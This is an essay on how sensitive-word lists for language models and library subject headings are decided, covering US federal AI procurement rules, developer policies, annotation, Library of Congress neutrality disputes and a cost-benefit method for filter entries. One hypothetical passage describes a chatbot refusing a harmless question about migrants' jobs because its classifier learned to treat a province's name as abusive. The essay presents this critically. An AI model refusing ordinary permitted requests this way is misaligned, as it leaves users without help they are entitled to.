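The United States government has used its power as a customer to set conditions on how language models are developed. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and that its developers don't deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

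Some of the failures Trump complained about were real. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them, and another that would celebrate the achievements of people of every race except white people.

The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. This comes close to a list of forbidden words, though the order contains no such list, and a nervous developer could turn it into a filter list in minutes. The order doesn't require this, and a model that refused to explain what systemic racism means would hardly be answering factual questions truthfully.

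The order binds the heads of agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. A developer with no federal customers has no duties under it, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Sellers can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. So a developer can keep a political judgment in its model if users can readily see that judgment. If a seller breaks the contract and doesn't fix the breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system. The order gives nobody else a right to enforce it, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot is biased can't sue under the order.

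### What federal buyers can ask to see

In December 2025, the White House budget office explained how agencies should carry out the order. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets two levels of disclosure. For every language model they buy, agencies must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. None of these has to describe the filters in detail.

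An agency that wants more assurance may also ask about system prompts, the results of bias tests and "the type of outputs restricted via content moderation and safety filters". Resellers may have to disclose classifiers and filters that they added. Even at this level, the guidance doesn't mention the entries on a word list, so an agency can follow it and buy a model without learning which words the filters catch.

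Vought's guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also doesn't cover AI that contractors use incidentally for their own administration, and agencies need only make their own checks on models under free, open-source licences. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts, and can terminate a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Lawyers writing on Mondaq were therefore slightly too mild in calling the guidance relatively limited on the grounds that it bans no particular model and only requires sellers to provide information.

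Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff instructions in May. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### How the contract wording changed in 2026

Most of the political language disappeared when officials drafted a contract clause from the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, published a draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June. The March draft mentioned DEI by name. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the June draft left it out. The summary also says that, under the June draft, the government must give a company written notice, enough information to understand the complaint and a chance to fix the problem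 before making it pay for the removal of a system. But another law firm, Jenner & Block, noted that the duty to comply had become stricter, because the March draft required a contractor to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles and the June draft required it to ensure that the system complied.

GSA issued the final wording at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. K. Sophie Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final wording mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25 per cent of the order concerned.

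Officials can still run automated tests on a model, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. The final clause also requires contractors to report within seven days any material change to the model that materially increases bias in its output.

In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that testing for bias is reasonable but that people could understand "ideological content" very differently. McSherry worried that officials could call some content ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final wording left less room for political misuse than the drafts, though an official could still try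 to coerce a company. Both are right about the text. Nobody has defined "unsolicited ideological content", and the power to suspend a model doesn't depend on a definition.

The clause is also temporary. GSA issued it as an exception to its existing regulations, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that a formal rulemaking will follow. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It takes precedence over a contractor's own policies or terms of service when they conflict.

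The Pentagon, by contrast, has kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with the White House directives and supplies template contract wording, which the armed services can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already written that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objective answers. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that the military needs accurate answers but asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

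As of December 2026, the federal government can demand documents from its suppliers, test their models, and suspend or drop them. It can't use these rules to make a developer publish a word list or change what it sells to everyone else. But a developer that would rather not maintain a separate federal version might change its model for all its customers, who would have no way of telling that a purchasing rule was the cause. The budget office's guidance does make a separate version easier, because it treats extra instructions and filters for a particular customer as useful evidence of compliance.

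### What developers publish about contested topics

For most users outside China, the developer's policy matters more than any government's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, listed the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They included assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and treating no topic as off limits, apart from fixed exceptions such as hateful content directed at protected groups and the targeted manipulation of political views.

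These rules are about conduct, so a reader can't use them to look up whether a particular word is treated as sensitive. To apply the rule on hateful content, OpenAI has to decide, in training its models, which groups are protected and where criticism of a group becomes hatred.

OpenAI also gives each rule a level that determines who can change it. The objectivity rule is at the user level, so businesses that build products on the model can set it aside, and so can users, for example by asking for a one-sided debate speech. Customers therefore partly decide how the policy is applied, within limits that only OpenAI can change.

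OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain and publishes new versions in a public repository, but said in 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post about every update. Anyone who thinks to look can find a changed rule by comparing two versions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more emphasis on explaining its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) describes a long document that sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, which the company uses in training. Anthropic thinks that explaining its intentions and reasons is more likely to give the model good values than a list of separate principles, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The constitution is the "final authority" on what Anthropic wants Claude to be, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it.

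Explaining reasons to a model helps it handle words that the people writing its rules didn't foresee. If a name for a group becomes an insult next year, a model that understands why it should avoid demeaning people may handle the word sensibly before anyone updates a list. Relying on reasons also leaves more to the model's judgment, which makes its handling of a particular word harder to predict. Anthropic accepts that the model may not always behave as the constitution describes, and promises to be open about the differences. This is a way to answer for errors, but the company chooses what to report.

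Anthropic also has a usage policy that governs customers, and the company can move a subject from one category to another at any time. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that a November 2026 revision ended a blanket ban on using Claude to target individual voters with personalised messages, and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. Political campaigning is a highly contested subject, and a private company ordered, wrote and applied the rule for it.

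### Annotators and their instructions

Developers turn a published policy into a working classifier using examples labeled by people, usually called annotators, whom they often hire through contractors. Annotators follow written instructions, so whoever writes those instructions effectively writes much of the list. A company can change the instructions without changing its public policy.

In CSET's translation, the Chinese standard requires companies to train annotators in the relevant laws and the labelling rules, and to let only those who pass an assessment label data. No one may both label and review the same task. Reviewers need only check a sample from each batch of labels that teach a model to perform tasks, but at least one reviewer must approve every label that teaches it to be safe. If a sample of task data contains illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the whole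 batch.

These measures make labels more consistent and give the company a record of who approved what, but they give annotators little say. An annotator who thinks a category is unfair still has to apply it or risk failing the next assessment, and the reviewer checks the label against the same instructions.

American buyers have less information. The budget office's guidance lets agencies ask about training that affects how factual a model's answers are, but it does not suggest requesting the instructions given to annotators. An agency might therefore read the system prompt and the summary of the filters and still not learn why a model avoids a certain word.

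### When nobody chose the word

The four powers are hardest to separate when a state sets the categories, a company picks the words, a contractor labels examples and a classifier generalises from them. For example, the Chinese standard includes discrimination by regional origin among its risks. A company might put 100 insults for people from various provinces into its keyword library and deliberately leave out the provinces' ordinary names. It might then collect sentences from online arguments and send them to a contractor, whose annotators mark each one as discriminatory or harmless.

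One province attracts a lot of abuse, most of which uses the province's plain name. Of 1,000 collected sentences that contain the name, 900 are abusive, and the annotators label all 1,000 correctly. The classifier learns from them that the name is a strong sign of abuse. When a user asks how migrants from that province can find work, the classifier's score crosses the threshold and the chatbot refuses to answer. The system now treats the name as sensitive, although the company had decided to keep it off the list.

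The state ordered the company to deal with regional discrimination, but it did not decide to treat the name as sensitive. Another company with the same order might have blocked different words or handled this name well. The annotators did not decide it either, because they judged sentences rather than the name itself, and they made no mistakes. The classifier only reproduced a pattern in its examples, so it would be odd to blame it.

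The company comes closest to having decided that the name was sensitive. Its staff chose to collect sentences from online arguments, where the name mostly appears in abuse, and they could have added ordinary news and travel writing. They also set the threshold and released the system without checking how it treated harmless questions about the provinces. None of them considered whether the name should be sensitive, but a different choice could have kept it usable.

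A defender of the company could reply, with some justification, that the state had pushed it towards caution. Officials may punish a company for an answer that offends them, while the test for excessive refusal can miss the loss of a whole subject. Under those conditions, a sensible manager sets a low threshold for blocking. The state then shares the blame for the general tendency to block too much, even if it did not help choose this word.

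The same problem could arise in US government contracting. GSA's clause allows automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and an agency might run them with its own classifier. If the classifier had learned to associate the word "equity" with political advocacy, it might mark down a model for a plain answer about home equity loans. The classifier would in effect be the government's list of sensitive words, and the contractor would have to answer for its error, even if no official had thought about the word.

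Complaints bring the word to somebody's attention. The Chinese standard requires companies to accept user complaints and set a time limit for handling them. Once a user has reported the refusal about migrants and an employee has looked at it, the company knows how its classifier treats the province's name. It can add harmless examples and retrain the classifier, or make an exception for the name. If it does neither, an identifiable person has decided that the word will stay sensitive.

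## What counts as a good reason for a term

An employee who reviews a complaint about a blocked word needs a reason to keep the word on the list or remove it. Cataloguers use the word "warrant" for the kind of evidence that justifies adding, changing or removing a term. They have argued for more than a century about which evidence should count, and Barité (2019), in *Towards a General Conception of Warrants*, found that scholars had proposed more than twenty kinds of warrant. Five of them recur in disputes over words for people.

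| Kind of warrant | Evidence for a term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Literary warrant | Authors use it in published works | Repeats the habits of the people who get published |
| User warrant | Readers search for it | Depends on which readers the cataloguer has in mind |
| Official usage | Laws and government bodies use it | Brings the government's point of view with it |
| Self-identification | The people it describes use it for themselves | Members of a group disagree, and some groups choose flattering names |
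| Catalogic warrant | A review finds that it helps readers or does them less harm | Reviewers have no agreed way to measure harm |

### Published works and readers' searches

E. Wyndham Hulme, the librarian of the British Patent Office, proposed literary warrant in 1911. Barité (2018) explains in *Literary Warrant* that Hulme wanted a heading only where books on the subject existed, regardless of how philosophers or scientists divided up knowledge. Gold has a place in the periodic table, but Hulme's scheme would have had no class for it if nobody had written a book about it. The idea is attractive because a cataloguer can count books without having an opinion about them.

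Library systems differ on how many books justify a new term. The editors of the Dewey Decimal Classification, a scheme of shelf numbers, consider a new subdivision once they find twenty works on a topic. The Library of Congress has told its cataloguers to create a heading when they first find a distinct topic in a work, but to assign headings only to topics that fill at least 20 per cent of a work. A topic that fills one chapter in each of fifty books could therefore go without a heading.

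The count also depends on what the library owns. The Library of Congress collects heavily in politics, law and military science because it serves Congress, and less systematically in medicine and agriculture. Counting books is better for showing that a subject exists than for choosing its name. According to the Library of Congress' *Subject Cataloging Manual* (2007), a heading should reflect the terminology of current literature on the topic, but authors writing on disputed topics seldom use the same terms. One way to check headings is to ask authors whether they recognise their own work in them, as Bullard did in two sets of interviews for *Typology of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works*.

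User warrant instead justifies a term by the words readers use. In 1876 Charles Cutter, an American librarian, made common usage the "supreme arbiter" in choosing names for subjects. David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote in 1951 that cataloguers should choose the heading they know or can presume readers will look under. Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, traces much of the bias in the headings to this rule, because cataloguers often had to presume what readers would look under. Joan Marshall, a critic of the headings, argued in 1977 that the reader they had in mind was American or Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual and male.

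The American standard for controlled vocabularies suggests counting how often people search for each synonym, and search records now remove some of the guesswork. An insult could come out ahead if enough people typed it. A catalogue can largely avoid this problem by approving another term and adding a cross-reference from the insult, so that people who search for the insult still find the same books. Search counts are therefore a strong reason to include a word somewhere in the record, but a fairly weak reason to make it the approved term.

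### Official usage, self-identification and harm

For legal topics, the Library of Congress suggests researching the language of the statutes, which makes sense because lawyers search in that language. This approach causes trouble when a legal term is also a name for people. For example, C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* reported that in 2016 a congressional committee told the Library to keep headings that matched title 8 of the US Code.

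Using a group's own name for itself gives the choice to the people who have to live with the word. The Library of Congress has acknowledged that many of its headings for Indigenous peoples in the United States and neighbouring countries are incorrect or offensive, and in 2024 it began a project to revise them to match the language the communities use.

The principle of self-identification is harder to apply to groups that people join because of their opinions. In late 2024 the Library considered and rejected a proposal to replace "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism", the name such feminists prefer. The four cataloguers who wrote *Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) welcome that decision because they think the preferred name hides what the group stands for. Yet they also want the Library to prioritise sources from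 the communities that headings describe. They can defend both positions by saying that self-identification should protect people marginalised for who they are, not for what they believe. This distinction is reasonable, but it rests on a judgment about harm that self-identification alone doesn't provide.

Under catalogic warrant, a term from Watson's *There was sex but no sexuality*, cataloguers examine the headings themselves and the hierarchy around them, and ask whether each heading is likely to benefit or harm readers and the wider library community. This can reveal faults they would miss in their normal work of choosing headings for a particular book. For example, the Library's list once connected "Gipsies" with "Rogues and vagabonds", and a cataloguer could have correctly assigned "Gipsies" to books for years without noticing the connection. But two reviewers can disagree about whether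 a heading harms anyone, and the approach provides no way to decide between them.

### Sanford Berman's critique

Sanford Berman was reviewing headings in this way half a century before the practice had a name. In the late 1960s he worked at the University of Zambia's library in Lusaka. *Evolution of a Subject Heading* (Ferris, 2022) recounts that the library's catalogue used the heading "Kafir", a derogatory word for Black South Africans that many of his colleagues found highly offensive. Older books about southern Africa used the word freely, so a count of titles might well have supported the heading.

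In 1971 Berman published *Prejudices and Antipathies*, a book attacking the Library of Congress's headings for people. He objected to phrases that treated a group as a problem or a threat, such as "Jewish question" and "Yellow peril". He also objected to unequal sets of headings. The list had "Jewish criminals" and "Negro criminals" but no matching headings for other groups, and "Intelligence levels" had subdivisions only for Chinese, Javanese, Jews, Negroes and Shilluks, a people of South Sudan.

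Reviewers were divided. Seymour Lubetzky, writing in 1972, called Berman emotional and bitter for finding political significance in a technical question. A more substantial objection was that biased headings only reflected biased books. This may explain why the list had headings for Jewish and Black criminals. If authors wrote books about crime among those two groups and no others, literary warrant would produce those two headings without any cataloguer meaning harm. Even so, the Library wouldn't have had to keep them, because a library can hold a prejudiced book without adopting its vocabulary. Perreault (1984) reviewed Berman's later book, *The Joy of Cataloging*, in the essay *A Representative of the New Left in American Subject Cataloguing*, and accused him of being unfamiliar with scholarly practice and the theory of the subject.

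Knowlton checked what had happened to the proposals in *Prejudices and Antipathies* by July 2003. Of 225 headings, the Library had changed 88 almost exactly as the book proposed and 54 in ways that partly met its objections, while 80 were unchanged, though these figures add up to only 222. The Library deleted "Jewish question" in 1984. It kept updated versions of the criminal headings the book objected to and added others, including "Irish American criminals" and "Italian American criminals", but still had none for white criminals. Some of the unchanged headings concern ordinary differences of opinion, such as whether "Poor" needs a link to "Capitalism". The most persistent bias Knowlton found was that religious headings without a qualifier still referred to Christianity.

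### "Asexuality" and two kinds of evidence

Watson's main example is a heading for asexuality, on which scholarly sources and self-identification seemed to conflict. The psychologist Anthony Bogaert published *Understanding Asexuality* in 2012. One book was enough for a new heading under the Library's rule, but cataloguers filed Bogaert's book under "Sex" and "Gender identity". A student who searched a university catalogue to learn about her own asexuality found works on plant and animal reproduction and on disorders of desire, and was too embarrassed to ask a librarian for help.

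In early 2016 two librarians, Catherine Oliver and Netanel Ganin, proposed the headings "Asexuality" and "Asexual people". The Library's editorial staff sent both back in March. They agreed that scholars regarded asexuality as a sexual identity or orientation, but said that some research linked it to biology. They also reasoned that an orientation is a preference for one or more genders, which asexual people lack. They suggested "Sex" as the broader term, asked for definitions from psychology or the biosciences, and said that Wikipedia was not an acceptable source.

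The Asexuality Visibility and Education Network, the largest organisation of its kind, defines an asexual person as someone who doesn't experience sexual attraction. One of the petitioners thought the clearest explanations were on websites where members of the communities concerned talked. The petitioners insisted on "Sexual orientation" as the broader term for asexuality. Readers who browse from that heading find asexuality beside bisexuality, rather than among works on biology, where it would be under "Sex".

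The petitioners resubmitted the proposals in April, citing the Network's website and two books from 2014, and the Library approved "Asexuality (Sexual orientation)" in July. The qualifier distinguished asexuality in people from asexuality in plants. The staff's request for scholarly sources had made the conflict seem more clear-cut than it was, because the staff had started with what scholars said and then set it aside in favour of their own definition of an orientation. Still, the community's view prevailed only after its supporters had found it in print, so a group whose members rarely publish would have had a harder time.

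Cataloguers have no agreed rule for what to do when different kinds of warrant, or reasons for choosing a term, conflict. Barité considers a method for combining them overdue, and reports that people who design classifications compromise between them every day.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

The Library of Congress also requires neutral wording, and a proposal can fail on this even with plenty of evidence behind it. Since 2017, its manual has included sheet H 204, under which proposed headings should "employ neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". The manual doesn't define "neutral" or "unbiased". Sheet H 1922, from 2024, defines offensive words as "derogatory terms that insult, disparage, offend, or denigrate people" on grounds that include race, religion, occupation, "social views" and "political views".

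People who call a heading neutral may mean that the Library takes no side in a dispute by using it, that it does not offend, or that it is consistent with how the Library treats comparable groups or subjects. Bailund and colleagues draw a related contrast between neutrality, meaning not getting involved, and lack of bias, meaning active fairness. Most librarians seem to mean not taking sides. This was the most common definition in a 2024 survey of Canadian academic librarians that the study cites, and 58 per cent of respondents disagreed that it is ethical to be neutral.

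A heading can pass one of these tests and fail another. "Holocaust denial literature" is not neutral toward deniers and no doubt offends them. The Library is right to use it anyway, because filing such books as ordinary histories of the Holocaust would mislead readers. The added headings for Irish and Italian American criminals made the treatment of ethnic groups more equal, but also gave more people a reason to be offended.

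Avoiding offence can also make a heading less accurate. When cataloguers proposed "Blackface", they placed it under "Racism in popular culture" and wrote in the scope note that such portrayals were usually meant to insult or degrade people of African descent. The Library put it under "Impersonation" instead and rewrote the note to describe makeup, mannerisms and speech. The new note is fair to performers, but readers can't learn from the record why blackface is notorious.

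### A study of rejected headings

Bailund and colleagues examined how the Library has used the idea of neutrality to turn down proposals. Their main source was the Summaries of Decisions from July 2005 to December 2024, in which the Library explains why it did not accept particular headings. They also read what cataloguers said about the decisions on mailing lists and elsewhere. They looked for recurring justifications and interpreted what those had in common.

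The Library explicitly cites neutrality in some of its decisions. In 2008 it refused "Water scarcity" and told cataloguers to keep using an existing heading, because "Water-supply is a neutral heading that does not require a judgment" about how much water there is. The study presents this as an application of H 204, but H 204 was issued nine years later, so the preference is older than the written rule.

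The decision on water is hard to defend under any of the three meanings. Measurements of supply and use can show whether a region has too little water, and few people would take offence at a statement that it does. The Library avoided a judgment that writers had already made in their books, and a reader who wants works on shortages has to pick them out from everything on water supply.

"White flight" is a harder case. In 2024 the African American Subject Funnel Project, a group of cataloguers who prepare proposals together, submitted it as a heading for white residents leaving areas where Black residents were arriving. They cited Kevin Kruse's book on Atlanta, which has the phrase in its title, two specialist encyclopedias and Wikipedia. The Library replied that it had no established pattern for headings that combine a migration with the social reasons for it. It added that starting such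 a pattern, "particularly in this case", would go against its preference for neutral and unbiased terms.

The proposal was strong by most kinds of warrant. Authors used the phrase, cataloguers said that readers searched for it, and the Supreme Court, the US Commission on Civil Rights and the Library itself had all used it. Cataloguers on a mailing list also disputed the claim that it had no precedent, pointing to "Great Migration, ca. 1914-ca. 1970" and "Amenity migration". The first is a weak precedent because its name gives no reason for the movement, but "Amenity migration" is a good one because it means moving somewhere for its pleasant surroundings.

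The Library could have replied that people don't mind being described as moving for the scenery, but many white families would deny that they moved because of race. Headings describe what books are about, though, and a historian who argues that cheap mortgages led white residents to leave the cities is still writing about white flight, even if a heading that names a contested motive does seem to take a side. The Library didn't answer the objections or change its decision. Bailund and colleagues conclude that the real reason was discomfort with a term that called out white racism. That is possible, and the phrase "particularly in this case" gives some reason to suspect it, but the published decision doesn't prove it.

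The Library rejected "White privilege" in 2011 and 2016, then accepted it in 2022 as "White privilege (Social structure)". H 204 came between the second rejection and the acceptance. A rule that calls for neutral terms without defining them evidently lets staff decide either way.

The study is strongest when it compares the Library's reasons for rejecting a term with the headings it already had. In 2020 the staff rejected "White fragility", saying that no heading ascribed an emotion or personality trait to a specific ethnic group or race. But the list had included "Post-apartheid depression", about the feelings of white Afrikaners, since 2010. In 2011 they rejected "Butch/femme (Gender identity)" as too narrow for a general vocabulary, although the vocabulary included "Madagascar hissing cockroaches as pets". They approved a similar gender identity heading the next year. In 2017 they rejected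 "Genocide denial", saying that "Genocide" covered it, but kept separate headings for denial of the Holocaust and of the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, as exceptions.

### How much the study can show

The Summaries of Decisions cover proposals that failed, so a study based on them reveals little about how proposals fare in general. The Library of Congress says its staff review thousands of proposals a year and accept most of them. Bailund and colleagues mention some successes, such as "Historically Black colleges and universities" in 2022 and "Gender-affirming care" in 2023, but they don't count acceptances and rejections. To show that the Library rejects headings about prejudice more often, they would need to compare the rejection rate for those proposals with the rate for all the others.

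They also chose which rejections to discuss and which of those to connect with neutrality. The connection is clear when the Library wrote "neutral", "judgment" or "pejorative". It is less clear for headings such as "Gay neighborhoods", where they infer it from the Library's unwillingness to start a new pattern. Some of the clearest cases do not involve marginalised people. The Library objected to "Dive bars" and "Banana republics" as pejorative and to "Zombie firms" as a judgment, which suggests that it dislikes loaded phrases in general, in addition to any special caution about race or sexuality.

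The four are not detached observers either. They argue for equity in place of neutrality and recommend reforms to that end. One of them, Michelle Cronquist, has also given a presentation on the successes and challenges of the funnel project that proposed "White flight". The quoted decisions are still real, and anyone can look them up. The study shows that the Library has applied its idea of neutrality inconsistently in a number of cases over nearly twenty years, but it can't show how typical those cases are.

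### The case for neutrality and the replies to it

Defenders of neutrality in libraries mostly mean equal treatment of users, not silence about injustice. James LaRue, a former director of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, describes neutrality as not denying people a shared resource because of how they think. Michael Dudley, in a 2023 manifesto, asks librarians to welcome all users equally and apply their procedures consistently. Bailund and colleagues quote both and admit that LaRue's version resembles equity.

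This view is strong when applied to headings. Thousands of libraries use the same vocabulary, and their readers disagree about a great deal. If cataloguers may choose terms to advance their values, so may the next people in charge, whose values could be very different. A cataloguer who has spent years arguing that headings should serve justice has no principled complaint when an official with another idea of justice takes over, but one who has insisted on evidence and equal treatment does. Minorities have the most to gain from these standards because they are seldom in charge.

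The most common objection to neutral treatment is that it preserves existing inequality. Anastasia Chiu, Fobazi Ettarh and Jennifer Ferretti, whom the study quotes, argue that neutrality relies on a society that is already equitable. The Library's reliance on patterns illustrates this. If staff judge new headings by their fit with old ones, and the old ones came from a century of unequal publishing, even a perfectly consistent cataloguer will keep rejecting the subjects that earlier cataloguers left out.

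Critics also say that refusing a term is a choice with consequences. Without a "White flight" heading, books on the subject are scattered under several broader ones, and a reader has to guess which. Bailund and colleagues make a similar argument about the Library's 2025 decision to follow the government's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Denali, which they treat as a result of staying out of politics. A defender of staying out could fairly answer that adopting a disputed name on a government's word doesn't count as doing so.

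These replies seriously weaken the idea that neutrality means not taking sides. For some subjects every available term favours somebody, and so does having no term. Defining neutrality as not giving offence works no better, particularly under H 1922, where a political movement can claim offence at an accurate description of its views. But the principle of treating like cases alike still holds, and the critics rely on it. Berman's complaint about the two headings for criminals was a demand for equal treatment, and so is the comparison of butch and femme identities with pet cockroaches. Equal treatment has to apply to the evidence as well as the wording, so that a term for a form of racism needs the same number of books to support it as a term for a kind of pet.

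### What would justify an entry on a filter list

A catalogue heading needs evidence that it will lead readers to the right material, while an entry on a filter list needs evidence about what happens when the word triggers the filter. The kinds of warrant that cataloguers use therefore carry over only in part. Published abuse that contains a word is a reason to consider filtering it, much as a published book is a reason to consider a heading, but it is not evidence about the harmless texts that contain the same word. Official usage can show that a regulator is worried about a subject. Self-identification matters differently for filters, because a group's own name for itself is the word its members are most likely to use, so filtering that word harms them most.

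Some lists of disputed words already include reasons. Europeana's *DE-BIAS Vocabulary*, made for museums, libraries and archives, has nearly 250 contentious terms in its English version, each with an explanation of its context and, where appropriate, suggestions for other wording. The compilers wanted to help people describe collections more carefully, and they say that replacing offensive language is not always advisable. An entry that leads to an explanation needs much less justification than one that leads to deletion, because a mistaken explanation wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time.

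Suppose a word occurs in 10,000 documents in a collection of training data, and 300 of them are abusive. If a filter deletes every document containing the word, only 3 per cent of the documents it deletes are abusive. That percentage alone doesn't settle whether the filter should include the word, though it seems to favour leaving it out.

If losing one ordinary harmless document counts as 1 unit of harm, deleting all 10,000 documents does 9,700 units of harm. It also prevents 300 times the harm that one abusive document would do if it stayed in, so deletion is worthwhile if that harm is more than about 32 units (9,700 divided by 300). If the abuse consists of crude insults, which will be common in the model's training data anyway, a developer might put the harm at 5 units per document. Deletion then prevents 1,500 units of harm, far less than it does. If each abusive document gives the home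 address of somebody in hiding, the developer might put the harm at 100 units. Deletion then prevents 30,000 units and is justified, even though 97 of every 100 deleted documents are harmless.

The loss depends on who wrote the other 9,700 documents. If they are near-identical advertisements produced by a machine, losing one hardly matters, and 0.1 units may be too high. If members of the group that the word names wrote most of them, and those documents make up most of the group's writing in the collection, each is hard to replace, and a developer might count losing one as 5 units.

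| Authors of the 9,700 harmless documents | Total cost of deletion | Insults (benefit 1,500) | Home addresses (benefit 30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that produces advertisements | 970 | Delete | Delete |
| A mixture of ordinary writers | 9,700 | Keep | Delete |
| Mostly members of the group the word names | 48,500 | Keep | Keep |

Only the weights differ between rows; the word and the 3 per cent stay the same. The weights are judgments, and reasonable people will disagree about them, especially the 5 for the group's own writing. A developer who writes them down at least lets critics challenge them. The group may also be the target of the 300 abusive documents. In that case, its members have an interest both in removing the abuse and in keeping their own writing, and they may disagree among themselves.

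The developer would have to estimate the 3 per cent figure by reading documents. In a random sample of 200 documents with the word, about six would be abusive, and a result of six is compatible with a true share of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. That range is precise enough for the cases in the table that aren't close. Reading the sample takes one person perhaps a day, and it also shows who wrote the harmless documents.

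Suppose instead that the word only selects documents for a classifier, which removes 240 of the 300 abusive ones and wrongly removes 485 of the 9,700 others. In the hardest case in the table, which weighs removing home addresses against losing the group's own writing, the benefit is 24,000 and the loss is 2,425. The evidence was too weak to justify deleting every document with the word, but it easily justifies running them through a classifier, so a reason for listing a word is always a reason for listing it for a particular use.

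Equal treatment is easier to check on a filter list than in a catalogue, because the share of abusive documents can be compared across terms. If a developer deletes documents that contain one religion's name when 3 per cent of them are abusive, but leaves another religion's name off the list when the share is 4 per cent, there should be a difference in the harm or in who wrote the documents to explain it.

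## How a term is revised, and who can see the list

At the Library of Congress, anyone can read a proposed subject heading and comment on it before staff decide. AI developers rarely let outsiders do the same with a filter list, and some keep the entries secret.

### From a proposal to an approved heading

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only the Library's cataloguers could propose headings. Since about 1993, other libraries have proposed them through the Subject Authority Cooperative Program (SACO). Members of the public can also email suggestions.

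A proposal usually starts with a book that no existing heading describes well. The cataloguer searches the vocabulary, looks up the words people use for the topic, and drafts a heading with its cross-references and any scope note. According to the Library of Congress, citing only the book is seldom enough, so cataloguers also cite reference works that suit the subject, such as an encyclopedia of science for a scientific term. They can also propose changes to existing headings.

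Staff assign each proposal to a tentative list, which the Library of Congress publishes monthly. They take comments for about a month from cataloguers, other librarians and archivists, lawmakers and the general public. A few lists have appeared with no comment period. The Library has capped each monthly list at 200 proposals because of its workload, not counting those for books awaiting publication. It holds the rest for later lists.

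Berthoud (2025), in *SACO Shorts*, describes the work inside the Library during this time. One policy specialist, with two or three assistants, takes charge of the list and starts reviewing it on the day it appears. They note corrections on an internal version called the red list, then check a revised version called the yellow list. Specialists can also make certain changes directly in the records without listing a proposal. So even this fairly open procedure has drafts and small edits that outsiders don't see.

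The staff then accept the proposal, return it for more work or reject it. They may also change the proposed wording before approving a heading. In 2021, for example, cataloguers asked the Library to replace "Evacuation and relocation", a euphemism in headings about the wartime imprisonment of Japanese Americans and others. They proposed "Forced removal and incarceration", but the Library chose "Forced removal and internment".

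The Library publishes accepted headings in an approved list and explains why it did not accept others in the Summaries of Decisions that Bailund and colleagues studied. It does not explain approvals, so someone whose objection to a heading fails may never learn why. The Library can also be slow to release its reasons. It circulated its *Summary of Decisions, Editorial Meeting Number 03, March 17, 2023* (2023) in mid-June, about three months after the meeting.

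### How comments stopped one change

The proposal to replace "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism" shows how librarians and cataloguers can use a comment period to challenge a change. *LCSH, Transparency, and the Impact of Collective Action*, an account by a supporter of the campaign against the change, follows the proposal from its appearance on a tentative list in late 2024. Within weeks, librarians had published an open letter, and a group of cataloguers had written a ten-page statement. The cataloguers compared how often published works and web pages used the two terms. They also pointed out that the proposer had mistakenly used the field for a broader term instead of the field for a former heading.

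More than 300 people sent comments, and the Library rejected the proposal at a meeting on 17 January 2025. In its published explanation, which Bailund and colleagues quote, the Library cited "over 300 email comments demanding rejection". That is a weak reason, because a well-organised group could send 300 emails in favour of a misleading term. The Library could have relied on the evidence about usage, which was much better. Still, the comment period brought out that evidence and exposed a technical error before the change reached thousands of catalogues.

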